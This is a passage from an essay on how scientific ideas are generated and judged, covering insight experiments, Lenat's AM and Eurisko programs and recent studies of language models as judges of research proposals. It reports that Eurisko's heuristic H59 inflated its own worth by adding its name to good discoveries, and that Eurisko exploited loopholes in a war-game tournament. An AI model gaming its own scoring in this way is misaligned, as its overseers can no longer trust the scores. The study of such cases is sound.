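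Even taken at face value, the effect would make the feeling of insight a weak filter for scientific hypotheses. In the word puzzles, the odds that an answer was right were about 16 to 1 with the feeling and 3.5 to 1 without it, a difference of between four and five times. But most new scientific hypotheses are wrong, unlike most of the answers people give to puzzles. If only 1 hypothesis in 1,000 is true and the feeling raises the odds by the same factor, a hypothesis that comes with the feeling still has less than a 0.5% chance of being true.

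### Hypotheses, experiments and laboratories

Unlike puzzle solvers, who have all the facts from the start, scientists have to choose what to observe. In *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988), David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar therefore described discovery as a search of two spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. They taught people to program a toy vehicle and asked them to find out what its repeat key, RPT, did when followed by a number.

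The number after RPT selected which steps the vehicle repeated, but most people first assumed it was a counter for how many times to repeat something. After the program "forward, left, fire, RPT 2", the vehicle repeated the last two steps once. A person who thought of the number as a counter could propose that the vehicle repeats the whole program twice, or only the last step twice, and be wrong each time. Some experiments, such as those with RPT 1, could not reveal the mistake because repeating the last step once fits either idea.

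Nearly everyone found the rule eventually, in one of two ways. The people Klahr and Dunbar called theorists thought of the selector idea by searching their memory and then tested it. The experimenters ran trials without a definite hypothesis until the results suggested one, and needed about twice as many trials. In a second study, people had to list possible rules before touching the vehicle. Some named the right one in advance, and the group then needed far fewer experiments. So asking people for more ideas can sometimes change how they represent the problem, at least if the new representation is familiar.

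Simon (1987), in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, accepted the two spaces and added a third space of representations. He explained insight as recognition, in which an expert sees a familiar pattern and retrieves associated knowledge from memory. This explanation fits the chess players at the checkerboard, but it is harder to apply when nobody has met the pattern before.

Dunbar later spent a year observing four molecular biology laboratories and recorded their weekly meetings, as he described in *How Scientists Really Reason* (1995) and later work. More than half of the experimental results were unexpected. The scientists usually blamed the method first, and began to reconsider their theory when the surprise persisted or recurred in related experiments. This was sensible because methods often fail, but it meant that a wrong representation could survive several results that contradicted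 it.

The scientists made many analogies when they were stuck, mostly to other experiments in biology and very rarely to anything remote. Two of the laboratories had the same technical problem with proteins sticking to a filter. Members of one laboratory, who all had much the same training, tried one adjustment after another for weeks. Members of the other, who had worked on different organisms and methods, found a solution by analogy during a single meeting. Two laboratories are far too few to show that varied backgrounds were the cause. But the case suggests that colleagues can help in discussion by describing the problem differently, or by questioning an assumption that the person working on it has stopped noticing.

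### How far puzzles resemble discovery

Batchelder and Alexander (2012), in *Insight Problem Solving*, list features that insight problems tend to share. Solvers are likely to start with a representation of the problem that cannot lead to the solution, a better representation leads to it quickly, and solvers already have all the knowledge they need. Batchelder had watched more than 2,000 students attempt such problems, but he and Alexander still concluded that very little is known about the thinking involved. They attributed this partly to a shortage of well-classified problems, informative measurements and results that carry over from one problem to another.

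The shared features also make puzzles a biased sample of problems. People collect brainteasers because the obvious representation fails, so experiments with them show that representation can limit problem solving, but not how often it does so in science. A puzzle solver also knows that an answer exists and will recognise it within seconds, whereas a scientist who changes representation may need years of work to find out whether the change was an improvement.

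Scientists often lack necessary knowledge too. Bragg's group could not have discovered that the peptide bond is flat just by looking at the problem differently. The group's whole-number rule was more like the students' assumption about plus signs, since anyone could easily have tried dropping it. Kepler needed new facts as well as new assumptions before he had the two columns of numbers that BACON received at the start.

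## Programs that judge what is interesting: AM and Eurisko

DENDRAL could compare a structure with a mass spectrum, and BACON could compare an equation with a table of data. Mathematicians have no such test for a new concept. The definition of a prime number is neither right nor wrong, so whoever thinks of it has to judge whether it deserves more work. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program of the same name that was designed to make this kind of judgement. The program invented mathematical concepts and looked for patterns in them, but it did not prove anything. It decided what to do next by estimating how interesting each possibility was.

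### How AM chose its next task

Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford University, gave AM 115 simple concepts, such as sets, equality and the composition of two operations, but no numbers. Each concept had about 25 slots for information such as its definition, examples and generalisations, and most were empty. A typical task was to fill one slot of one concept, for instance by finding examples of sets.

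AM used about 250 rules of thumb, called *heuristics*, to propose tasks and help carry them out. According to one, if a concept has very few examples, a more general version may be more interesting. According to another, the extreme cases of an interesting operation are worth examining. AM considered only tasks that some heuristic had proposed, so removing a heuristic left it with fewer tasks, whereas removing a rule from DENDRAL left more structures to consider.

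AM kept proposed tasks on a list called the *agenda* and always took the one with the highest priority. Each task had one or more reasons, each with a numerical rating. To calculate a task's priority, AM squared the ratings, added them up and took the square root, so one reason rated 200 counted as much as four rated 100. It then multiplied the result by a weighted average of the worth of the concept, the slot and the type of action, with the concept counting for half. Worth could be as high as 1,000, and a concept's worth rose when AM found something surprising about it. Tasks with a higher priority also got more computing time.

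Lenat reckoned that AM had a few thousand possible tasks at a typical moment, of which a person would find about six reasonable.

### From sets to prime numbers

AM reached prime numbers in five main steps:

1. It looked for examples of equal structures (sets, lists and the like) and found few. It therefore tried weaker versions of equality, one of which was "has the same size as".
2. It replaced each structure with a standard one of the same size, made of identical marks. These collections of marks were its numbers.
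3. Merging two collections gave addition. AM arrived at multiplication in four different ways, and the coincidence raised multiplication's worth.
4. It inverted multiplication, which gave all the ways of writing a number as a product, and from these it got the number's divisors.
5. It looked at numbers with very few divisors. Those with three, such as 49, were all squares, and their square roots all had exactly two. AM raised the worth of "numbers with two divisors" from 100 to 600, and Lenat told it to call them primes.

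AM conjectured that every number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It predicted that the first would be useful and that the second, known as Goldbach's conjecture, would be "cute but useless". AM had derived primes from divisors, so one of its heuristics implied that the useful conjectures about primes would involve multiplication or division. Lenat agreed, but the heuristic did not account for what the conjecture might lead to.

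At least once, AM's judgement was better than Lenat's. Lenat thought it was wasting time on numbers with unusually many divisors, but AM had several highly rated reasons to continue, and it found a regularity in their prime factors. Lenat worked out a small theory of these numbers by hand, then learned that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined them in 1915.

Lenat estimated that AM produced 25 winning concepts, 100 acceptable ones and 60 losers, such as the set of even primes, which contains only the number 2. AM spent an average of 1.5 tasks on each loser and about twice as many on each winner, so its ranking favoured the better concepts, though not strongly. Lenat sorted the concepts himself, and one sign of a winner was that mathematicians already knew and used it.

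### How much the ranking mattered

Lenat also changed the way AM ranked its tasks and watched how quickly it made its major discoveries.

| Change | Effect on the major discoveries |
|---|---|
| Give all 115 starting concepts the same initial worth | About 3 times slower, with the delay shrinking over time |
| Keep the worth of every concept the same throughout | About 5 times slower, with the delay growing |
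| Alternate between the top task and a random one | Less than 2 times slower |
| Choose at random among the top 20 tasks | About 3 times slower |
| Choose at random from the whole agenda, never drop a task, and start all concepts with the same worth | At least 100 times slower |

AM needed a rough ranking far more than a precise one. Choosing at random from the top 20 tasks meant taking the tenth-best on average, but poor tasks also received little computing time, so they did limited harm. AM floundered when it chose from the whole agenda of about 500 tasks. These figures are Lenat's rough estimates, and they don't isolate the effect of pruning, because the tasks AM chose also determined which concepts it had to work with later.

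Removing a single concept could harm AM's results more than most of these changes. Without the concept of equality, AM never discovered numbers and instead produced dull facts about sets and lists.

### Why AM ran down

AM could run for about an hour of computing time before it ran out of memory, but its work was already getting worse by then. In one run, it printed a warning that no task on its agenda had an interestingness rating above 200.

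Lenat attributed this to AM's heuristics, which were tied to the concepts it started with. When AM reached numbers, it had few rules about them and had to use rules about objects in general. Lenat called heuristics "compiled hindsight". People learn which questions about primes are worth asking by working on primes, but AM could not learn this even after inventing the concept.

AM kept generating concepts even after its standard of interest failed. It could always combine two existing concepts, and at one stage it kept composing the operation "compose" with itself, until Lenat added a rule against such repetition. More computing time would have given AM more concepts and less basis for choosing among them. A present-day language model used as a judge can draw on much more hindsight, but that hindsight also comes from earlier work.

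### Eurisko and the heuristic that took the credit

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, was meant to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts. Lenat's *EURISKO* describes how the program treated each heuristic as a concept that had its own worth and that other heuristics could examine, change or delete.

In one case, a heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, so another heuristic suggested generalising it. Eurisko changed an "and" to an "or" in the quick check for whether H12 might apply. The new version passed the check much more often but was relevant no more often, so Eurisko deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One forbade that particular change, and another forbade any generalisation of the quick check. Most of these rules were probably too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept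 the first rule and a variant of the second.

Eurisko's heuristics could corrupt their own scores. One called H59 soon reached almost the maximum worth, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the conjectures really were valuable, checking that highly rated heuristics were credited with good discoveries would not have exposed H59. Lenat had trouble preventing this because heuristics could change any part of the program, including a safeguard. He finally stopped them from changing a small part of the code. This protected the scoring from tampering but did not ensure that the scores measured usefulness.

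In elementary mathematics, Eurisko considered another thousand concepts in about 500 hours. It judged 200 of them interesting, and people who inspected them agreed. Eleven were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had lacked.

### The Traveller tournament

Eurisko did better at designing fleets for the Traveller war game, where a simulated battle could show which of two designs was stronger. Each player in the game's national tournament had a trillion credits to spend on up to 100 spaceships, and the rules filled well over a hundred pages. Each ship had about 50 adjustable features, so nobody could try every fleet.

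Lenat entered the game's rules by hand and supplied a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko changed the design, simulated a battle between the old and new fleets, and tried to express the difference between winner and loser as a design rule. It then used those rules to guide further changes. It gradually moved to many small, slow, heavily armoured ships. It also discovered by accident that the enemy could not hit a tiny lifeboat, which was the only survivor of a losing fleet. Eurisko included one such ship in its fleet from then on.

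Eurisko's final fleet had 96 ships, while most opponents had about 20. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the opponent lost 5, leaving 81 against 15. Eurisko destroyed the remaining 15 in four more exchanges. Its fleet won the 1981 tournament. The organisers then changed the rules to remove the loopholes it had used, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

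Eurisko used 1,300 hours of computing time on the game. About every 12 hours, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics that seemed invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and the program about 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone.

If that is right, the percentages don't measure separate contributions, since removing either contributor would have lost the tournament. Lenat may have done a great deal of selecting in his reviews, which at one every 12 hours came to about a hundred. Nobody measured how much they narrowed the search, but if we assume that one in three halved the directions Eurisko might take, together they would have narrowed it by more than 30 halvings, or a factor of several billion. Lenat had never played the game, but he could recognise a faulty rule before Eurisko wasted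 many hours on it.

### Why changing programs produced mathematics

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) found AM's techniques obscure despite its performance. They used it as an example of a wider problem in artificial intelligence, where researchers built impressive programs but didn't make clear how they worked, which left others little to build on.

For example, AM got from "same size" to numbers with an operation called Canonize, which Lenat had supplied at the start. Canonize takes a strict relation and a looser one, here equality and "same size", and creates standard forms that are equal whenever the originals satisfy the looser relation. In Lenat's summary of a good run, which lists 256 tasks, AM applied Canonize only once, to get numbers. Lenat considered it unfair to give AM guidance that could help in only one situation, and Canonize is a general operation. But that run doesn't show how much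 of the discovery was built into Canonize.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1983) attributed AM's success to how it represented concepts. Lenat explained in his account of Eurisko that AM stored each definition as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by changing these programs. For example, the definition of a set of sets checks that something is a set and that all its members are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives the definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so small changes to short Lisp programs often produced meaningful mathematics. Lenat wrote that this made AM's success look more like a fluke.

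The same explanation accounts for part of AM's decline. As AM ran, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changes to the longer ones seldom made sense. The number of possible definitions grows quickly with length, just as the number of possible molecules grew with size in DENDRAL, so a program with little guidance has a fair chance of finding useful concepts only if their definitions are short.

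Heuristics were harder, because some had conditions or actions more than a page long. When Lenat first applied AM's methods to them, the results were nearly always useless. Over several years he divided the code among dozens of specialised slots, which reduced the average piece from 60 lines to 3, and the same kinds of change began to produce useful heuristics. Eurisko needed about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. The better representation therefore improved the heuristics the program generated, without any improvement in how it judged them.

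This plausibly explains why AM worked, but it doesn't show which heuristics were necessary. Lenat had considered removing them one at a time but decided to wait until AM was more developed. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a success as a display of novel behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its results.

### Selection that the record leaves out

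People also did some of the selecting for AM. Lenat developed its heuristics partly by working backwards from known discoveries, and added some to correct particular faults. The user supplied efficient procedures for finding square roots, factors and divisors when AM's own were too slow. Lenat also chose what to publish. The 256 tasks come from what was perhaps AM's best run overall, and his worked example of how AM discovered primes leaves out tasks that led elsewhere.

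Lenat disclosed all of this, but the statements "AM discovered prime numbers" and "Eurisko won the tournament" leave it out, so someone who relied on them would overestimate how well a machine can choose among its own ideas. To measure the effect of Lenat's reviews, an experimenter could run Eurisko several times with and without them, using the same computing time, and have the fleets fight one another. A third set of runs, in which someone deleted as many heuristics at random as the reviews had removed, would show whether Lenat's judgement had helped or whether Eurisko had just benefited from having fewer rules.

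## Judging ideas before they are tested

Nobody checked how good Lenat's judgement was when he went through Eurisko's heuristics. Since then, researchers have measured how well people and language models judge scientific ideas, but they have used different standards, and a judge can do well by one and badly by another. Some researchers compare the judgement with the result of carrying out the idea, some with expert opinion, and some with what the field later publishes or cites.

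### How well people choose

In the product-idea experiment, students chose ideas that were no better than their average one. The psychologists Eric Rietzschel, Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe had found much the same in 2006. People who brainstormed separately produced more ideas, and more original ones, than people who brainstormed together, but the ideas they selected were no better. Neither set of people selected reliably better than chance. In a later experiment, people tended to prefer feasible ideas to original ones unless the researchers told them to look for creative ideas.

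Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, measured how often peer reviewers agree, using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in fields from physics to the social sciences. When they compared pairs of papers from the same conference, independent reviewers preferred the same paper in 61 per cent of cases, against the 50 per cent expected by chance.

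To see what such a percentage is worth, one can convert it into the correlation ρ used earlier for pruning quality. If a judge's scores and the true values are jointly normal, then for randomly chosen pairs:

share of pairs in the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The last column of the table shows how many standard deviations above average the judge's favourite of 100 candidates should be, according to the earlier formula, ρ × m(N).

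| Pairs in the right order | ρ | Expected value of the favourite out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| 65% | 0.45 | 1.14 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.47 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 2.03 |
| 100% | 1 | 2.51 |

By the same conversion, 61 per cent agreement between two reviewers corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 between their scores. If each score is a mixture of the paper's merit and the reviewer's independent error, each reviewer's correlation with merit is the square root of 0.34, or about 0.58, which is fairly good. But if reviewers share a prejudice, such as a liking for fashionable topics, they will agree more often and this estimate will be too high.

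In 2021, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence compared reviewers' scores for papers submitted to the 2014 NeurIPS machine learning conference with the papers' later citations. The two were correlated among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Such reviewing can still be useful when good candidates are rare, because most of the benefit then comes from rejecting bad ones. However, these reviewers were reading finished papers with results, and judging an idea before anyone has tried it is presumably harder.

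### What changed when researchers carried out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well reviewers can judge research ideas before anyone carries them out. In their earlier study, expert reviewers had scored proposals for new ways of prompting language models, some written by researchers and some by an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent's proposals got higher scores. For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one proposal, assigned at random within their preferred topics. Nineteen of the proposals were by people and 24 by the agent. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, scored the results from 1 to 10.

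| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas lost between one and two points on every measure, significantly more than the human ideas did. The model's lead disappeared and the human ideas ended up ahead, but with only 43 ideas, that final difference could be due to chance.

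Although the average scores for human ideas were stable, the correlation between an idea's scores before and after testing was weak in most cases, and for the excitement of the model's ideas it was moderately negative. Part of this is noise, since each project had only four or five reviewers, but the reviewers still seem to have been poor at predicting which ideas would do well.

The reviewers also made a shared mistake about the model's ideas, which is worse for pruning because asking more reviewers would not correct it. On effectiveness, the model's ideas went from 1.17 points ahead to 0.66 behind. That 1.83-point swing is nearly as large as the standard deviation of individual reviewers' scores, about 2.

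The reviewers' comments suggest a reason. Before execution, they often assumed the method would work and asked whether the paper would be interesting if it did. Afterwards, nearly all considered how well it had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements they had overlooked in the proposal. Some of the model's proposals had also included expensive studies with human evaluators. In six projects the researchers replaced these with automatic evaluation, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

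Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind the models of late 2026, so the study gives little evidence of how good models' ideas are now. Its findings about reviewers are less out of date. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026), a smaller blind study, paired 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites. A judge who saw only the text preferred the rewrite in ten cases, and searching the literature did not prevent this. Those ten rewrites might have worked, but the researchers' versions had the advantage of evidence that the text did not show.

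### Models that predict results

Experts rarely see how the ideas they reject would have turned out, so they get little practice at predicting which ideas will work. A language model can be trained on many published results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from AI papers, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and recorded which idea did better on most of the benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and added a program that found and summarised relevant earlier papers. They then tested this system on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was too recent to be in GPT-4.1's original training data.

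The trained system was right 77 per cent of the time. Without this training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the period did no better than chance, even with the retrieved papers. So the models' considerable general knowledge of AI research was not enough to judge the ideas.

Twenty-five researchers, five to a topic, also judged 45 pairs on topics they knew. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9 per cent), while the system was right for 29 (64.4 per cent). The best researcher on each topic, chosen in hindsight, would have brought the human total to 27. With so few pairs, each percentage is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so the system's lead over people is less certain than its score on the full test.

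The researchers' individual answers matched the majority vote 75 per cent of the time, not far above the 69 per cent expected if five people answered by tossing coins. The chance figure is that high because each person's answer is part of the vote.

Papers usually report that their new method beats older ones, so a judge might score well just by recognising which idea is newer. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that their system was about as accurate when the newer idea lost as when it won. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other shortcuts, and found that the system somewhat favoured complicated and specialised ideas. On pairs where such features pointed to the wrong answer, its accuracy fell to about 61 per cent. They propose training an idea generator on the system's scores, but the generator would probably pick up the same preference.

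The most realistic test used unpublished ideas that researchers had implemented, spending about 103 hours on each. The system correctly predicted whether an idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) got a similar result with a much smaller model. After training on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, the model picked the better one 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5. This was partly hindsight, because the training and test sets covered the same years and the model could learn which kinds of method had won in that period. However, they report that its skill carried over to later papers in other fields.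 They also left out the hardest pairs, those with nearly equal scores. A version trained to explain its reasoning scored 71 per cent. When Wen's group had tried something similar using GPT-4.1's own explanations, accuracy fell to chance, presumably because a model that is guessing doesn't produce explanations worth learning from.

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) reported an earlier success in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. On BrainBench, a test they built, models beat experts, and a model they had tuned on neuroscience papers did better still. The models were also right more often when they were confident. But as Wen and colleagues point out, the task was to tell a real abstract from a copy with altered results. A reader can do that partly by noticing which results fit the rest of the abstract, which isn't possible with a new proposal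 because it has no results yet.

Even moderate accuracy is useful when ideas take a long time to carry out. The 64.4 per cent accuracy in the comparison with experts corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44. If a judge that accurate picks one proposal from 100, that proposal's expected value is 1.1 standard deviations above average. To do as well without a judge, a laboratory would have to carry out four or five randomly chosen proposals, at about 100 hours each, and keep the best.

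### Scientists rate the models' hypotheses

Many ideas have no known result to compare them with, so researchers use experts' opinions instead. In the largest such study, a survey, Bao and colleagues invited the researchers who wrote 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A language model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, the background and the researchers' own hypotheses. A filter discarded cases where the puzzle or background revealed the hypotheses. Then 26 other models proposed hypotheses for the same puzzles.

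Each author rated five of the AI-generated hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. After removing careless answers, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. Few people could know these puzzles better, but the authors also had competing hypotheses of their own and knew that the ones they were rating came from AI.

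The models hardly ever proposed a null hypothesis, meaning that an expected effect is absent. The scientists did so in only 0.8 per cent of papers, but every model did it far less often. In 90.6 per cent of the cases where the scientists had proposed a null hypothesis, no model did. Neither more background text nor web search closed the gap. Bao's group suspect that models have read too few null results, because scientists seldom publish them. They found no consistent difference between models with and without preference optimisation, so preference optimisation is probably not the main cause. A well-supported null result lets other scientists discard a whole line of work.

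They also searched for null statements in the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences. The share of abstracts with at least one had been rising, but it fell after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AI may have contributed, for instance by drawing researchers to questions where null results are rarer, but the timing alone doesn't show that. AI editing doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the null statements stayed in when the team had a model polish 100,000 older abstracts.

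Ordinary chat models converged on similar hypotheses, but reasoning models' hypotheses varied as much as the scientists' own. Chen's group, by contrast, had found that reasoning narrowed a model's ideas. The results are compatible because Chen's group counted kinds of gap and method, while Bao's measured how far apart the hypotheses were in meaning. Hypotheses about quite different things can still follow the same pattern.

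The scientists chose cautiously. A hypothesis's probability of being true affected their willingness to pursue it more than twice as much as its novelty or its feasibility. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own work. Frequently cited scientists were less willing to pursue any of the models' hypotheses, although they did not rate them as worse. If a model seldom writes unusual hypotheses and scientists then choose the familiar ones, both steps reduce the number of unusual ideas that are pursued.

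### Models as judges of ideas

Bao's group then gave three models the same rating instructions as the scientists. The best was a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that could search the web, but no model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on any question. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the models placed nearly everything a little above the middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use the whole scale made little difference. If the order is right, a laboratory can still take the top ten ideas despite the narrow range of scores, but a system that discards everything below a fixed score would discard almost nothing.

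The models also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the averages were 6.67 and 4.36 on a nine-point scale. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found a similar preference in judgements of research questions. They reconstructed 1,434 questions from 746 computer science papers and had models write alternatives from the same background. Model judges usually rated the alternatives as more novel, while human experts preferred the original questions far more often and considered many of the alternatives narrow or too close to one earlier paper. The scoring favoured the alternatives because it compared the best of five with a single original. If all six were equally good and none tied, the best of the five would win 83 per cent of the time. The high win rates alone are therefore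 weak evidence of a bias, and the experts' disagreement with the models is better evidence.

Training can improve agreement with experts. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, to give each hypothesis a score s, such that:

probability that a scientist rates A above B = 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

For example, a lead of 0.8 in the score means a probability of 69 per cent. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the scientists' ratings as closely as possible. On new pairs in biology, the trained model correctly predicted the scientist's preference 69 per cent of the time for novelty, 62 per cent for feasibility and 67 per cent for probability. On average, this was 14 percentage points better than the strongest existing judges.

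Bao's group also note that their model did better than the 61 per cent agreement between conference reviewers. That comparison is less convincing because the tasks differ. Two reviewers may disagree about a paper because they want different things from it, whereas the trained model only had to predict how one person had ranked hypotheses about one puzzle.

### Research proposals on AI safety

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied AI safety, a field in which results often cannot show whether a proposal was good, because much of the research concerns the risks of AI systems that do not exist yet. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

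At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Baig's group analysed the discussions to find out why. In 17 per cent of the disagreements, someone had misread the proposal, which discussion can correct. In 23 per cent, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21 per cent, they differed over how much importance, novelty and practicality should count, which no experiment can settle.

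For the final benchmark, Baig's group kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the choices 60 per cent of the time, and the other 18 models scored within the range expected from guessing.

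With 92 pairs, 60 per cent is only just outside that range. If 19 models guessed independently, at least one would do as well about 40 per cent of the time. However, Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent with more reasoning effort, and by the same amount when it scored the proposals one at a time. That makes pure luck less likely, although both tests used the same pairs.

Some of the models' mistakes were unrelated to research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy on the 18 affected pairs by 17 points. Such faults are fairly easy to correct, and correcting them might narrow the gap between the models and people.

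### Better designs, but not better questions

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (November 2026), Hall and Myers separated the choice of a question from the design of the study. They had 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. The models first read summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist who had supervised Hall. Doctoral students and language models then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. These judges chose which design was more convincing and which study would teach more about an important question.

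Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9 per cent of the time, but they preferred the designs of nearly every model released in 2026 to Snyder's more than half the time. Early models' designs tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which cannot rule out the effects of other differences between the states. Newer models' designs used natural experiments, in which an accident or rule assigns a policy almost at random. Graders still mostly preferred Snyder's designs for the importance of their questions.

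Snyder had some disadvantages in the comparison of designs. Many of the papers were decades old, and the models could draw on what political scientists had learned about research design since. Snyder also had to carry out the studies, while nobody has checked whether the data for the models' designs exist. Proposals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had looked better than people's too, but no longer did once they were tried. But the result agrees with *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), in which the best model beat experts at designing and interpreting experiments on a fixed problem.

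The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers therefore wonder whether the quality of a question in political science is a real property that a model could learn, or something people value partly because another person chose it. If the graders had chosen at random, though, the models' questions would have won about half the time. They won less often, so at least some graders must share a preference, which could be for important questions or just for the kind of question political scientists are used to.

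### What disagreement with experts means

When a model disagrees with experts, either may be wrong, and their level of agreement alone does not determine which is the better judge. Suppose experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the true merit of ideas, and a model's ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with the experts'. If the two sets of ratings are related only because both partly detect merit, the model's correlation with merit is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, and it is a better judge than the experts. If the model has only learned to imitate the experts imperfectly, its correlation with merit is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and it is nearly useless.

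This is why Wen's system could succeed while models scored poorly on TASTE. Wen's system learned from results and did better than experts who were guessing. A system trained to imitate those experts would have been guessing too. TASTE scores models on their agreement with researchers, so a model would lose points for correctly predicting which proposals would work when the researchers were wrong.

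This may not explain most of the models' low scores, because a judge that changes its answer when two proposals switch order is making errors of its own. Experts may also well judge what matters more accurately than they predict benchmark scores, which are narrow and rather noisy.

### What the field publishes and cites

A third standard is what scientists go on to do. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature on four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with the papers that people published in 2026. They summarised each proposal and paper by its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. They then measured how much of each human paper's summary also appeared in similar proposals, giving rare matches more weight.

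Human papers overlap with one another by only 11 to 14 per cent on this measure. The agents' proposals overlapped with human papers 18 per cent as much, on average. They often shared a problem or motivation with a human paper, but seldom an approach, and hardly ever a research plan. The first comparison was somewhat unfair, because it set 300 proposals against between 1,136 and 5,188 papers. When Zhong's group increased the number of proposals to match, by up to 17 times, the overlap rose only slightly and then levelled off.

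Low overlap could mean that the agents had found good ideas that people missed. To check, eleven reviewers scored 192 proposals and papers without knowing their source. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave the papers 71 for expected success and the proposals 50. Proposals that matched no human paper scored 47, so they did not look like neglected opportunities. But the papers had an advantage because researchers could drop whatever failed before publishing. A fairer comparison would use people's proposals from the beginning of 2026, including those they later abandoned. The six models were also not the strongest available.

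Overlap with published work does not necessarily indicate quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the largest number of human ideas, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest scores.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Jingqi Tong and others, 2026) measures taste by citations. Citations are useful for training a judge because they are plentiful and cover every field, but a judge can predict them without understanding the idea. For the physicists studied by Sinatra's group, a judge that ignored the ideas but recognised the authors and knew each one's personal factor, Q, would make predictions that correlate with citations at a ρ of √0.18, or about 0.42. It would put 64 per cent of pairs in the right order.

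Actual results are better to learn from, but collecting them takes a lot of work. Wen's group got their 6,000 training pairs with little work because other researchers had already run the experiments and published the scores. In a field without such records, carrying out even 1,000 ideas at 100 hours each would take one person about fifty years of full-time work. Where tests are easy to run, a laboratory can collect thousands of results and train a good judge, but it has less need for one because it can test the ideas directly.

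## Discovery where testing is cheap and exact: mathematics and algorithms

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often test a candidate idea exactly and with little effort, so these fields come closest to not needing a judge. Methods that generate and score large numbers of candidates have improved bounds in these fields that had stood for decades (Zitnik, 2026, *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*). These are therefore the fields where producing many ideas is most likely to be enough for discovery.

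### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

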